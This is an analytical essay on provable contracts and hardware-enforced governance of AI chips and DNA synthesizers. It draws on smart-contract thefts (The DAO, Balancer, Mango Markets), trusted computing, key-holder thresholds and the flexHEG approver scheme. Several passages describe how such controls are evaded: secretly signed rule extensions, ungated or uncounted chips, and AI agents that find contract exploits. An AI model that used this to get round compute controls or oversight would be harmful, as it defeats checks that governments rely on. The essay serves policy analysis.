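The DAO, an investment fund that ran as an Ethereum contract, raised about $150 million in spring 2016. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in it and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, which gave others time to debate how to respond.

They argued about whether to rewrite the ledger. The Ethereum Foundation's position was that "no decision is the right one" and that it could not make the decision alone (Wilcke 2016, *To fork or not to fork*). On 20 July most of the network switched to a version of the ledger that moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Buterin (2016, *Hard Fork Completed*) called this an "irregular state change" and estimated that roughly 85% of miners (the operators who added entries to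 the ledger) were on the new version. Six days later the foundation put its resources behind that version, citing a vote among ether holders and the choices of other software makers (Buterin 2016, *Onward from the Hard Fork*).

Fortune (2016) reported opponents' complaints that some of the influential people lobbying for the change had money in The DAO. A minority kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still held about 5% of all the coins, worth around $7 million. The code had been binding only while most operators agreed to run it.

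### Two contracts with proofs

Ethereum's deposit contract is the best example of successful smart contract verification. It takes deposits from people who want to help run the network, and it has received tens of millions of ether since 2020 without a known theft. Daejun Park, Yi Zhang and Grigore Roșu, of the company Runtime Verification, proved its compiled code correct before launch. In the process, they found several critical faults, some caused by compiler bugs. But the contract was relatively easy to secure because it has no function for paying money out.

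On 3 November 2025, attackers used a rounding error to take more than $100 million from the second version of Balancer, an exchange built from smart contracts, on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Suppose a customer buys 9 units of one token, each worth 1.1 units of another. The fair price is 9.9 units, but a program that rounds down charges 9, a discount of about 9%. On an order of a billion units, the same error is less than one part in a billion. Balancer's programmers had noted in the code that they expected the effect to be minimal, and it was for a pool of normal size, but the attackers first made the pools so small that the error became significant.

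Balancer was partly verified. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) is candid about what the company had proved in 2022:

1. Customers' shares in a pool never add up to more than the total number of shares.
2. Nobody can create new shares unless the pool's assets grow.

A theft doesn't have to break either rule. Take a pool with 1,000 shares and $1,000, and let a thief extract $900 through bad prices. Customers still hold 1,000 shares and nobody has created any, but each share is now worth 10 cents instead of a dollar. Certora identifies two further properties that would have exposed the flaw. One is that swapping a token for another and back never leaves a customer with more than before. The other is that a share never loses value. If *A* is the pool's assets and *S* the number of shares, every operation has to satisfy

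*A′*/*S′* ≥ *A*/*S*.

Certora had also simplified the pool's arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, which can hide small rounding errors.

Human reviewers nearly found the flaw. In October 2021, the auditing firm Trail of Bits reported the same rounding problem in a related type of pool, but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it and rated its severity "undetermined". In September 2022, the firm reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but that review didn't cover the mathematical library. OpenZeppelin, another auditor, had examined only versions written before the flaw appeared, according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025).

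People then overruled the code again. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* describes how the blockchain Berachain halted its whole network and the company StakeWise destroyed about $19 million of its own tokens in the attackers' accounts. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts total losses, including those of projects that had copied Balancer's code, at over $125 million. About $45 million of that was reportedly recovered, but a laboratory that had released a virus could not recover it by similar means.

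### Prices, neighbours and keys

The tracing firm Chainalysis estimates that thieves stole about $3.8 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, $1.7 billion in 2023, $2.2 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. These totals overstate the losses caused by faulty code, because many of the thefts involved no flaw in a contract and would not have been prevented by a proof about the code.

A smart contract can read only the data on its ledger. To pay out on crop insurance, it needs somebody to report the rainfall, and to lend against a token, it needs the token's price. Programmers call the source of such data an oracle, and the difficulty of trusting it the oracle problem. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token and borrowed about $110 million against it from the lending platform Mango Markets. The platform worked correctly, but it relied on the price he had pushed up. Within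 days he returned about $67 million under a deal approved by a vote of the platform's token holders, and kept the rest. Taking prices from several markets makes such manipulation more expensive, but a trader may still be able to move them all.

Agreements about mathematics don't have this problem. In one of Omohundro's examples, a contract contains a software specification and accepts a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. The programmer could be an untrusted AI in an untrusted country, since nothing outside the contract needs checking.

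Contracts also call one another, and people combine them in ways their programmers didn't consider. The DAO's flaw was exploitable only because the recipient of a payment could be a program, which requested another payment before the fund had recorded the first. A proof about one contract has to allow for every contract that might call it, including ones not yet written.

Many contracts also have an upgrade key that lets administrators replace the program. A theorem about the old program doesn't cover the new one. Even without an upgrade, anyone who can get the required signatures can move the money. In February 2025 attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by deceiving the staff who approved its transfers, and the contract accepted the signatures because they were genuine. KelpDAO, another cryptocurrency project, lost $292 million in 2026 after passing an audit. Runtime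 Verification recommends listing everyone a system depends on and working out what would happen if an attacker took over each one. The deposit contract does well on this test because it needs no price data and has no upgrade key.

### AI agents that look for flaws

In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic published a test of AI agents on 405 contracts that people had successfully attacked between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, the agents broke 207 of them, which had held about $550 million. Because some of those attacks may have been in the models' training data, the researchers also ran two models on 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in all. The search cost $3,476 with OpenAI's GPT-5, or about $1.22 per contract.

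That was barely profitable, but models improve quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm reported that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws in a new set of tests, compared with 32% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. Szabo's vending machine was safe because breaking in cost more than the cash inside was worth, and AI is lowering the cost of breaking into every smart contract.

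Defenders can run the same search before publishing a contract and use AI to write proofs, which should remove many ordinary bugs. This helps less with a missing rule like Balancer's, because a prover establishes only the properties someone specifies, while an attacker's AI looks for any way to take the money.

### Mistake, duress and changed circumstances

The DAO's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words, which seems to make anything the code allowed legitimate. Courts have sometimes held people to what their programs did, but they have not gone that far. In 2017 a fault at the Singapore exchange Quoine caused programs to complete trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the other party, B2C2, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected Quoine's plea of mistake and ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Since no person had made the trades, the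 court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the software, and found no plan to profit from an error.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York threw out the convictions, partly because the evidence didn't show that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango Markets, which let anyone borrow automatically. The judge threw out the other counts because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. The case suggests that the law may not fill the gaps in a specification.

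If someone signs a smart contract at gunpoint, the cryptographic signature is still valid and the contract still pays out. English law lets the victim cancel an agreement made under duress, and the Law Commission of England and Wales suggested in 2021 that a court unable to alter the ledger could order a second transaction to reverse the first. That helps only if the court can find the recipient and force them to comply.

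Ordinary law also excuses people when an unforeseen event makes a promise impossible to keep, and it lets them break a promise and pay damages, which is sometimes better for everyone. A contract that nobody can break removes both options. Suppose a pandemic starts and laboratory A needs 300 units to design a vaccine. The gate will block this, even if B agrees to it, unless the contract contains an emergency exception. If it does, somebody has to certify the emergency, and that person's signature becomes the easiest way past the limit.

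Governments have been careful to keep a way out of treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A treaty enforced by hardware could include the same clause, with the hardware lifting its restrictions three months after a member gives notice. The treaty would then delay a government that wanted to leave, but not stop it.

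### Could such contracts end social dilemmas?

Tegmark and Omohundro write that networks of provable contracts could "completely eliminate social dilemmas", situations in which everyone acts selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. *Worldview and Projects* describes how governments could use such contracts for treaties enforced by hardware.

The argument works well for two parties. Suppose laboratories A and B can each restrain themselves or race, with these benefits to A and B respectively:

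| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1. Suppose they are then offered a contract that forces both to hold back, but only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way. Signing never leaves A worse off, and the same is true for B, so both can safely sign.

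Agreement gets harder with more parties. If ten countries must all sign, any one of them can block the contract or demand concessions for joining. If nine signatures are enough, each country would like to be the one that stays out and races to develop AI while the others hold back. Enforcement doesn't solve this, because it binds only the countries that have signed.

Some dilemmas are also better left unsolved. Companies that fix prices are each tempted to undercut the others, and customers benefit when the agreement collapses. An unbreakable contract would prevent that collapse. Omohundro suggests building the harm to outsiders into contracts, so that those who cause it have to take it into account. Someone then has to estimate the harm, and the outsiders may not be part of the negotiation.

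In August 2024 Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose 1998 design for digital money influenced Bitcoin, questioned the plan in a comment on *Worldview and Projects*. Dai doubted that anyone could formalise the properties we want from a society while philosophers still disagree about what values and goals are. Dai repeated an example from *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (Dai, 2012), in which an AI persuades you to give up your goals with a convincing but wrong argument. Whether you have kept your property rights depends on what your goals really were, which no one knows how to specify. Dai added that cryptographers have spent decades on much simpler definitions of security, and still publish proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on the wrong definition.

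Omohundro replied that society could start with precise mechanisms that already exist, such as prediction markets and voting rules, and prove that machines implement them correctly. Dai thought this more feasible but far less ambitious, since a correctly implemented vote does nothing about engineered viruses. He also couldn't see how it offered an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that the proposal was only a first stage and a pause would be welcome but unstable, so people should use any time it gave them to build provable infrastructure.

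Dai's doubts are decisive against a contract meant to protect human values in general, but they matter much less for a limit of 100 units a month, which needs no theory of values. Yet Balancer also had a simple goal, that no customer should be able to take other people's money, and its specialists wrote down the right property only after the theft.

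## Who holds the keys and writes the rules

Somebody has to be able to repair a specification with a missing rule, like Balancer's, and anyone who can repair it can also weaken it. So if a device enforces a rule its owner can't change, whoever can change the rule controls the device. Computer companies proposed such devices for homes and offices around 2000, and in the dispute that followed, critics raised most of the political objections that also apply to provable contracts.

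### Trusted computing

In 1999 Intel, Microsoft, IBM, HP and Compaq founded an alliance, later the Trusted Computing Group, to standardise a security chip for PCs. The chip, now called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), stores keys and keeps hashes of the software the PC loads. It can withhold a key unless the hashes match expected values, and it supports remote attestation. Microsoft also planned a larger system, Palladium, which would add protected memory and a secure path from the keyboard to the screen.

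Anderson (2003) argued in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* that trusted computing would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. Disney could send a film only to PCs that ran an approved player, and could limit how often or in which country people watched it. A law firm that had received protected documents from a thousand clients would need a certificate from each client before it could move the files to a rival's word processor. A court could order a software company to delete a document from every computer that held it. Owners could switch the chip off, but it would then withhold the keys to their files, and Anderson expected that by 2008 owners might find this intolerable.

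David Safford, who worked on the chip at IBM, had already answered an earlier version of these arguments in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He pointed out that the chip only responds to requests and can't stop a program from running. The lists of approved hardware and banned serial numbers that critics described did not exist. IBM's designers had built the chip to protect owners from viruses, not to resist the owners, who could unplug it. IBM had not recorded the keys that would let a chip prove to outsiders that it was genuine, because no customer had asked. Safford thought copy protection was "stupid", but said blaming the chip for it was like banning encryption because terrorists use it. By 2003 Anderson also described the chip as passive and said the control lay in the software and online servers around it.

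Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought most of the design was useful and objected mainly to attestation. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) gave the example of banks that insisted on Microsoft's browser. Customers could make another browser identify itself as Microsoft's, but not if the bank demanded a signed report from the chip. The developers replied that giving such a report was voluntary. Schoen answered that people who needed the bank would have little choice. When Intel published a policy on owners' choices for its own version, Schoen (2003) judged it useful but unable to prevent abuse, in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*.

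Schoen's remedy was "Owner Override", which would let a physically present owner, but not a virus, make the chip report any software the owner chose. The companies resisted the idea, according to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*. A legal alternative was to leave the chip unchanged and punish companies that misused attestation. Stanford CIS (2003) compared the two and did not settle on either, partly because a company can easily present an anti-competitive motive as a security measure.

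Schoen acknowledged that Owner Override would make it impossible to trust a computation on a stranger's machine. An inspector checking a rival country's DNA synthesizer needs to trust such a computation. With Owner Override, the owner could remove the synthesizer's proof gate and have the machine report that it was still there. Provable contracts therefore depend on the feature Schoen wanted to remove, which is reporting that the owner can't falsify. Changing the chip can't resolve his objection, so the contracts need limits on the people who control the chip.

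### What the industry built

Microsoft dropped most of Palladium. The initiative "petered out after widespread opposition", according to *Trusted Computing 2.0* (2011), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. The TPM survived, mainly to store disk-encryption keys safely, and Windows 11 has required one since 2021.

The 2011 post described a new plan called secure boot, in which a PC's firmware (its built-in startup code) runs only programs signed with an approved key. The researchers feared that owners would be unable to turn it off. A month later, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trusted Computing 2.1* (2011) suggested that a government such as Turkey's might pressure Microsoft. For Windows 8 (2012), Microsoft required manufacturers to let owners disable secure boot on ordinary PCs, but prohibited that option on tablets with ARM processors. For Windows 10, it let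 PC manufacturers decide whether to offer the option. Most PCs can still run Linux, though usually with a small startup program that Microsoft has signed.

In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the original plans "treacherous computing." He withdrew part of the warning in a 2015 note to the essay because he considered the TPM harmless after it had failed as a basis for attestation. He later renewed the warning. By 2022 a new version of the TPM supported attestation, and Google was using a similar check on phones. Some banking apps would not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Google's Android system, much as Schoen had feared for browsers.

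Safford was right about the chip of 2002 and Anderson's forecast for 2008 was wrong, but the critics understood the incentives well. Attestation took almost twenty years to become common, and did so once phones made it convenient. An agreement about AI chips would have to last at least that long, so its safeguards have to cover both the rules the devices start with and any they could enforce later.

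### Copy protection

Film and music companies have the longest experience of enforcing rules on devices that other people own. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Its licensing company generated every device's keys from one secret table *M* of 40 × 40 numbers. A device has a public list *v* of forty zeros and ones, and its secret keys are *Mv*. When devices with lists *u* and *v* connect, they calculate

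*v* · *Mu*  and  *u* · *Mv*.

The table is symmetric, so both devices get the same number, which they use to set up the encryption. In 2001 Scott Crosby and colleagues showed that someone who extracted the keys of about 40 devices could work out *M* by solving simultaneous equations. In September 2010 somebody posted *M* on the internet, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. The licensing company could blacklist a stolen device key, but anyone with *M* can make as many new keys as they like. A regulator who derived every synthesizer's key from one master secret would be taking the same risk.

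In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs that installed copy-protection software on Windows PCs and hid it from their owners. The software concealed any file whose name began with a certain string, and virus writers soon gave their own files such names. Sony's first removal tool opened another security hole, and the company recalled the discs. Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, exposed the software on 31 October. Alex Halderman and Edward Felten at Princeton had found problems about a month earlier but delayed publishing while they took legal advice.

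One worry was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids people in the United States to circumvent technical controls on copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so the law also applies to machines that contain it. In 2003 the printer maker Lexmark used the law to get a court order against a company selling chips that made other firms' cartridges work in Lexmark printers, although an appeals court overturned the order the next year. The Librarian of Congress grants exceptions every three years. Since 2015 these have covered some repairs to cars and tractors and some security research, but they don't permit anyone to sell the tools that most owners would need.

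A government that required proof gates would want a law against tampering with them. A law modeled on the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act would discourage the people most likely to find flaws. Roche's attack on the YubiKey and the attacks on Intel's protected memory came to light because researchers could buy the equipment and publish what they found.

### Four powers over a device

With a synthesizer, it helps to separate four kinds of authority.

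| Power | What its holder decides | What a corrupt or careless holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing specifications | Which sequences the machine must refuse | Omit a dangerous sequence, or ban a competitor's harmless one |
| Certifying devices | Which machines have a sound gate | Approve a machine with a hidden way past the gate |
| Issuing signatures | Which orders or laboratories get a licence | License a terrorist, or refuse a political opponent |
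| Changing the checker | Which program decides whether a proof is valid | Make every machine accept anything, or make them all stop |

The power to change the checker is the greatest of these, because a new checker can ignore the specification and the signatures. If a gate checks real safety proofs, the power to issue signatures matters much less, since a valid proof passes no matter who sends it. This gives proof checking a political advantage over licensing, but Omohundro's licence check for synthesizers lacks that advantage.

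Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications with help from AI, which could suggest properties that people had overlooked. An AI that people don't trust to run the synthesizer could then influence what the synthesizer permits, so the writers would have to check whether its suggestions served its own goals.

### Clipper

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the chip and kept its cipher secret. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies, NIST and an office of the Treasury, would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to calls.

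Splitting the key protected callers from one dishonest official, but both agencies answered to the same president. The chip also failed to guarantee police access to calls. Every call carried a field that identified the chip to the police, and only a 16-bit checksum protected this field. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could keep the police from identifying the chip's key by trying random fields until one passed the checksum, which would take 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes. Civil liberties groups and computer companies opposed the plan, few people outside the government bought the phones, and by 1996 the government had abandoned it.

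### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company whose signatures browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In summer 2011 an attacker broke into its network and issued at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used a false Google certificate to intercept the connections of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware security modules, which made them hard to copy. But the attacker controlled the servers that sent signing requests to the modules, so the modules signed the false certificates.

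DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and did not tell the public. The break-in became known in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which had its own record of Google's keys. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September. Many Dutch government services used its certificates, however, and Microsoft delayed the update that blocked them in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. A regulator that signs licences for every synthesizer in a country would be even harder to cut off.

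Browsers trusted hundreds of organisations like DigiNotar, and any one of them could vouch for any website. If 100 authorities each have an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Adding authorities makes such a system weaker, because an attacker needs only one.

### Two failures in secure boot

Secure boot's top-level key, the platform key, usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer. Whoever holds it can change the list of who may approve startup software. AMI, a company that writes firmware for many manufacturers, included a sample key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" and expected manufacturers to replace it. In July 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that hundreds of models had shipped with sample keys, including products from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. The earliest affected firmware dated from 2012.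 Somebody had also published the secret half of one key, protected by a four-character password. An attacker with that key and administrator access to an affected PC could approve any startup program.

Binarly named the problem PKfail. The signature check worked correctly. Certifying the finished product should have caught the mistake, since the key's certificate contained a plain-English warning.

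The other failure was poor planning for change. Most PCs sold since 2012 rely on certificates that Microsoft created in 2011 to last 15 years. Two of them expired in late June 2026, and the one for Windows' own startup program expired in October. A PC without the 2023 replacements still starts, because firmware generally checks who signed a program and ignores the date, and it still gets ordinary Windows updates. But it misses new protection for its startup process, because Microsoft can no longer use the old certificates to authorise new startup software or new lists of banned programs.

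Replacing one of the certificates required signatures from both Microsoft and the PC's manufacturer. This sensibly keeps Microsoft from changing the list alone, but a manufacturer that has closed or lost its key can't approve the change, so the owner may have to install the certificate by hand. The makers of a proof gate would have to choose between ignoring expiry dates, which lets a stolen key work for longer, and enforcing them, which could stop every machine that hadn't been updated on the same day.

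### Five signatures out of seven

DigiNotar's attacker needed control of only one organisation. A device can instead demand several signatures before it accepts a new rule. Suppose seven organisations each hold a key and any five must sign. If each is corrupt with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least five are corrupt is

21 × 0.05^5 × 0.95^2 + 7 × 0.05^6 × 0.95 + 0.05^7 ≈ 6 in a million.

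Honest holders may also refuse, lose their keys or fail to answer. If each does so with probability 10%, a needed change fails when three or more are missing, which has probability

1 − (0.9^7 + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9^6 + 21 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^5) ≈ 2.6%.

Changing the threshold exchanges one risk for the other.

| Signatures needed | Enough holders are corrupt | A needed change is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 194 in a million | 0.3% |
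| 5 of 7 | 6 in a million | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.1 in a million | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | Under 0.001 in a million | 52% |

These figures are based on the assumption that each holder is compromised independently, which is the weakest part of the calculation. If a single event, such as a flaw in software they all use, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting all seven holders, the risk for five signatures rises from 6 to about 1,006 in a million. At Bybit, several people approved the theft because the attackers had deceived them all in the same way. The holders should therefore use different equipment, live under different governments and check each request separately.

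The risk of corruption also grows over time. Suppose an honest holder has a 5% chance of becoming corrupt each year, and nobody notices when it happens. After ten years, each holder has a 40% chance of being corrupt, and the chance that five or more are corrupt is almost 10%. Regularly replacing the holders and their keys prevents this buildup.

The holders can also share one key. In Adi Shamir's 1979 method, the key is a point on a curve, and each holder gets another point. If any two of three holders are enough to recover the key, the curve is a straight line. For example, if the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, the holders get the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and reveal the 7, but one point is consistent with every possible key. A scheme that requires five of seven holders uses a curve of degree four, and real systems use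 remainders after division by a large prime so that a share reveals nothing about the key. Combining the shares creates a complete key that somebody could steal, so newer methods let the holders sign jointly without assembling it.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's central address directory, already uses a five-of-seven arrangement. It has given smartcards to seven people around the world, and any five can help restore the backup of the directory's main signing key. Ordinary signing takes place in filmed ceremonies with at least three people from a separate group of seven. In February 2020, a safe that would not open delayed one of these ceremonies for several days. The delay was only an inconvenience because ICANN prepares signatures months in advance.

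### Public logs and open designs

Requiring several signatures makes abuse harder, and keeping a public log lets others see it when it happens. After the DigiNotar affair, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. Chrome has required newly issued certificates to be in such logs since 2018. Google can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

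A log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one number stands for the whole log. Showing that a certificate is among a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte, so a small device can check it. The operator can't remove an entry without changing the final number, but could still show different logs to different people, so observers have to compare the numbers they receive.

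A synthesizer could refuse any new rule that had not been in a public log for a week, which would give inspectors time to object before the rule took effect. An urgent repair to a faulty checker would also have to wait a week unless the rules allowed a faster route, which an attacker would try to use.

Open designs let outsiders look for flaws and hidden controls in the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025) go further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the part of the flexHEG plan that deals with states. They suggest that rival countries should design the components together and justify each choice. They point to suspicions that the NSA had weakened two American standards, the DES cipher and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, whose designs were published without the reasons behind them. The suspicion about DES was partly mistaken. Its key was short, but its designers revealed in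 the 1990s that some of the unexplained choices had made it stronger against an attack outsiders didn't yet know about. The suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG was much better founded, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

Omohundro suggests that organisations like NIST could write provable contracts for common security needs and share them widely. NIST has the expertise, but it would have held half of every Clipper key, and it published the random number generator suspected of having a backdoor. Other governments would therefore want to see the reasons for every line of a contract it wrote.

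### Rules for changing the rules

A meta-contract governs changes to other contracts. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine ambitious ones that make contracts comply with local law or even encode basic human values. A much more modest one could let the two laboratories that agreed to a limit of 100 units of computing a month change it to anything from 50 to 150, with five of seven signatures and 30 days' notice.

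Such a rule can give a lasting guarantee. If the original contract has a property *Q*, and the meta-contract accepts a replacement only with a proof that it also has *Q*, then every later contract has *Q*. For the laboratories, *Q* could be "the limit never exceeds 150 units". The guarantee ends if somebody can change the meta-contract. A further meta-contract could govern those changes, but at some level either a group of people can change the rules or nobody can correct a mistake in them.

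Blockchain projects already use simple meta-contracts, in which a project's token holders vote on changes to its code. In September 2021, voters at the lending platform Compound approved an update with an error that paid some users far too many tokens. Everybody could see the error, but every change had to go through a process that took about a week, so the payments couldn't be stopped at once. Tokens worth tens of millions of dollars went to the wrong people.

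Beanstalk, another project, had a faster procedure for passing emergency proposals with two-thirds of the votes. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about a billion dollars for a single transaction, used it to get that majority, and passed a proposal that handed over the project's money. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The vote followed the rules, which did not require voters to have a lasting interest in the project. States can't borrow votes for a few seconds, but a small state might sell its vote or give in to pressure.

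### FlexHEG's plan for states

Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules for AI chips with guarantee processors. It could be anyone from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie start with a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, all of whom must sign any change to the rules. They expect powerful countries to insist on this veto, because a majority could otherwise write rules that slow the kind of chip a rival uses. Smaller countries could share one approver.

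Requiring unanimous approval makes it hard to impose a rule for political advantage, but also hard to respond to a new danger. If three approvers each independently refuse 10% of needed changes, together they block 27% of them. In practice, the most risk-tolerant government would set the system's level of caution.

Each set of rules would expire, and every chip would stop if the approvers couldn't agree on a replacement. One government could use the deadline for blackmail, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules.

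That creates a new way to cheat. All the approvers could sign a stricter rule while enough of them secretly sign an extension of the old one. They could then report the new version from their known data centres and keep running the old version on chips they claimed had been lost in transit. The proposed remedies include chips that report which version they are running and devices that hold the approvers' keys and number every signature. A chip that accepted only rules from a public log would also make a secret extension much harder, provided everyone saw the same log.

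The most worrying case is a country that learns to break the restrictions on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any change, leaving its rivals bound by rules it could ignore. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only report what they do would probably be more stable than one in which chips block forbidden work. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once.

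They support this with a simple model of two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth nothing. A race ends in catastrophe for both with probability *D*, and otherwise the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability *P*. Neither side gains by cheating if

*W*(1 − *D*)*P* < 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *D* = 10%, the agreement holds as long as *P* is below 74%. If *W*, the value of winning, is 2 instead, *P* has to be below 56%, so a slight advantage from moving first is enough to break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge how sensitive the result is to *W*, which nobody can measure. They also note that under a reporting agreement each side keeps chips that it could immediately use for forbidden work.

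Their preference matters for provable contracts because a chip that reports but doesn't refuse has no proof gate. It relies instead on the fear of retaliation, which Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to replace.

### Surveillance and rule by a few

In 2003 Anderson imagined an American president with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off its PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. A licence that AI chips need to keep running would be a real version of the second button. A government could also use the licence at home against a newspaper, a university or an opposition party that depended on AI.

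Aarne and Petrie accept that a system like theirs has significant potential for abuse, and offer several safeguards:

- Guarantee processors would go only into specialised AI chips, not phones or home computers.
- A licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so no government could switch off a chip alone.
- Small groups of chips could always run anything, and nobody could withdraw permission for certain approved models. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights.
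- Later rules could only become looser, which would rule out new demands on owners but also any response to a new danger.

They also argue that the chips would not allow arbitrary surveillance, because owners would know what they were being asked to show and could refuse an illegal demand. Trusted computing's developers made a similar argument when they called attestation voluntary, and Schoen's answer still applies. A company that can't get customers or a licence without a report isn't free to refuse one. The design does limit what a report reveals, which is an improvement on having inspectors read a company's code.

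Their broader reply is that governments will act anyway if they come to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that the United States already controls chip exports. A shared system with a published design would be more private and harder to abuse than one government's secret monitoring. This argument is persuasive if the shared system replaces national controls. But a government could keep its own controls and add the new ones, and once the hardware is in place, extending its use takes only a signed update.

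Tegmark and Omohundro warn that technical safety work will be useless if the first company to build superintelligence captures its government. They list "provably compliant governance" among the problems for others to solve, but offer no design for it. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023) runs about two hours and covers the risks of totalitarianism for roughly two and a half minutes.

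Requiring several governments to sign protects them from one another, but it protects their citizens much less. Governments that disagree about trade and territory might readily agree to stop chips from running a model that helps people to organise protests or evade censorship. This could happen even if all the signatures were genuine, the log was complete and every chip enforced the rule correctly. The main technical defence against such an agreement is the guaranteed freedom to run small workloads, which Aarne and Petrie expect to be very difficult to build into the first versions.

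## Ways around the enforced devices

A rule enforced by gates has no effect on a machine without one, even if every government has signed the rule. Someone can evade it by using older equipment, smuggling or manufacturing new equipment, making do with less computing power, or getting a person to do what the gate stops a machine from doing.

### Chips already in use

The world's existing AI chips have no proof gates. Analysts measure their combined computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would match it. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026. At the speed assumed earlier for an accelerator, 10,000 of them can complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so 15 million could do 1,500 such runs at once.

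AI chips probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If every chip made from January 2028 on had a gate, the last ungated ones would wear out between 2031 and 2034. Some owners would keep theirs running longer, because ungated chips would become more valuable once nobody could buy new ones.

The ungated share of computing power would shrink faster than that, because the total is growing quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the old chips would supply 30% of the total after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three, even if none wore out. Growth may since have slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate,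 the shares would be 40%, 16% and 6%.

The old chips' shrinking share of computing power is reassuring if the danger comes from the largest models of the day, but not if it comes from a fixed amount of computing, because the old chips can still do everything they could before. Old DNA synthesizers are worse in this respect, since any that still work can make the same sequences as ever.

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips, using manufacturers' records and any government registers. Some owners would then send their chips back for retrofitting. Inspectors would visit other owners at random to check that the chips were still there and that nobody had assembled them into an unregistered cluster. Aarne and Petrie expect high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips, in large data centres, and already keep records for export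 controls. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so an agreement between those two countries could cover about four-fifths of it.

A census that missed 1% of 15 million H100-equivalents would leave 150,000 uncounted, enough for 15 simultaneous runs of 10²⁵ operations each if someone gathered them. Aarne and Petrie accept that a government could pressure companies to falsify their records, and that it would be very hard to prove that no secret data centres exist.

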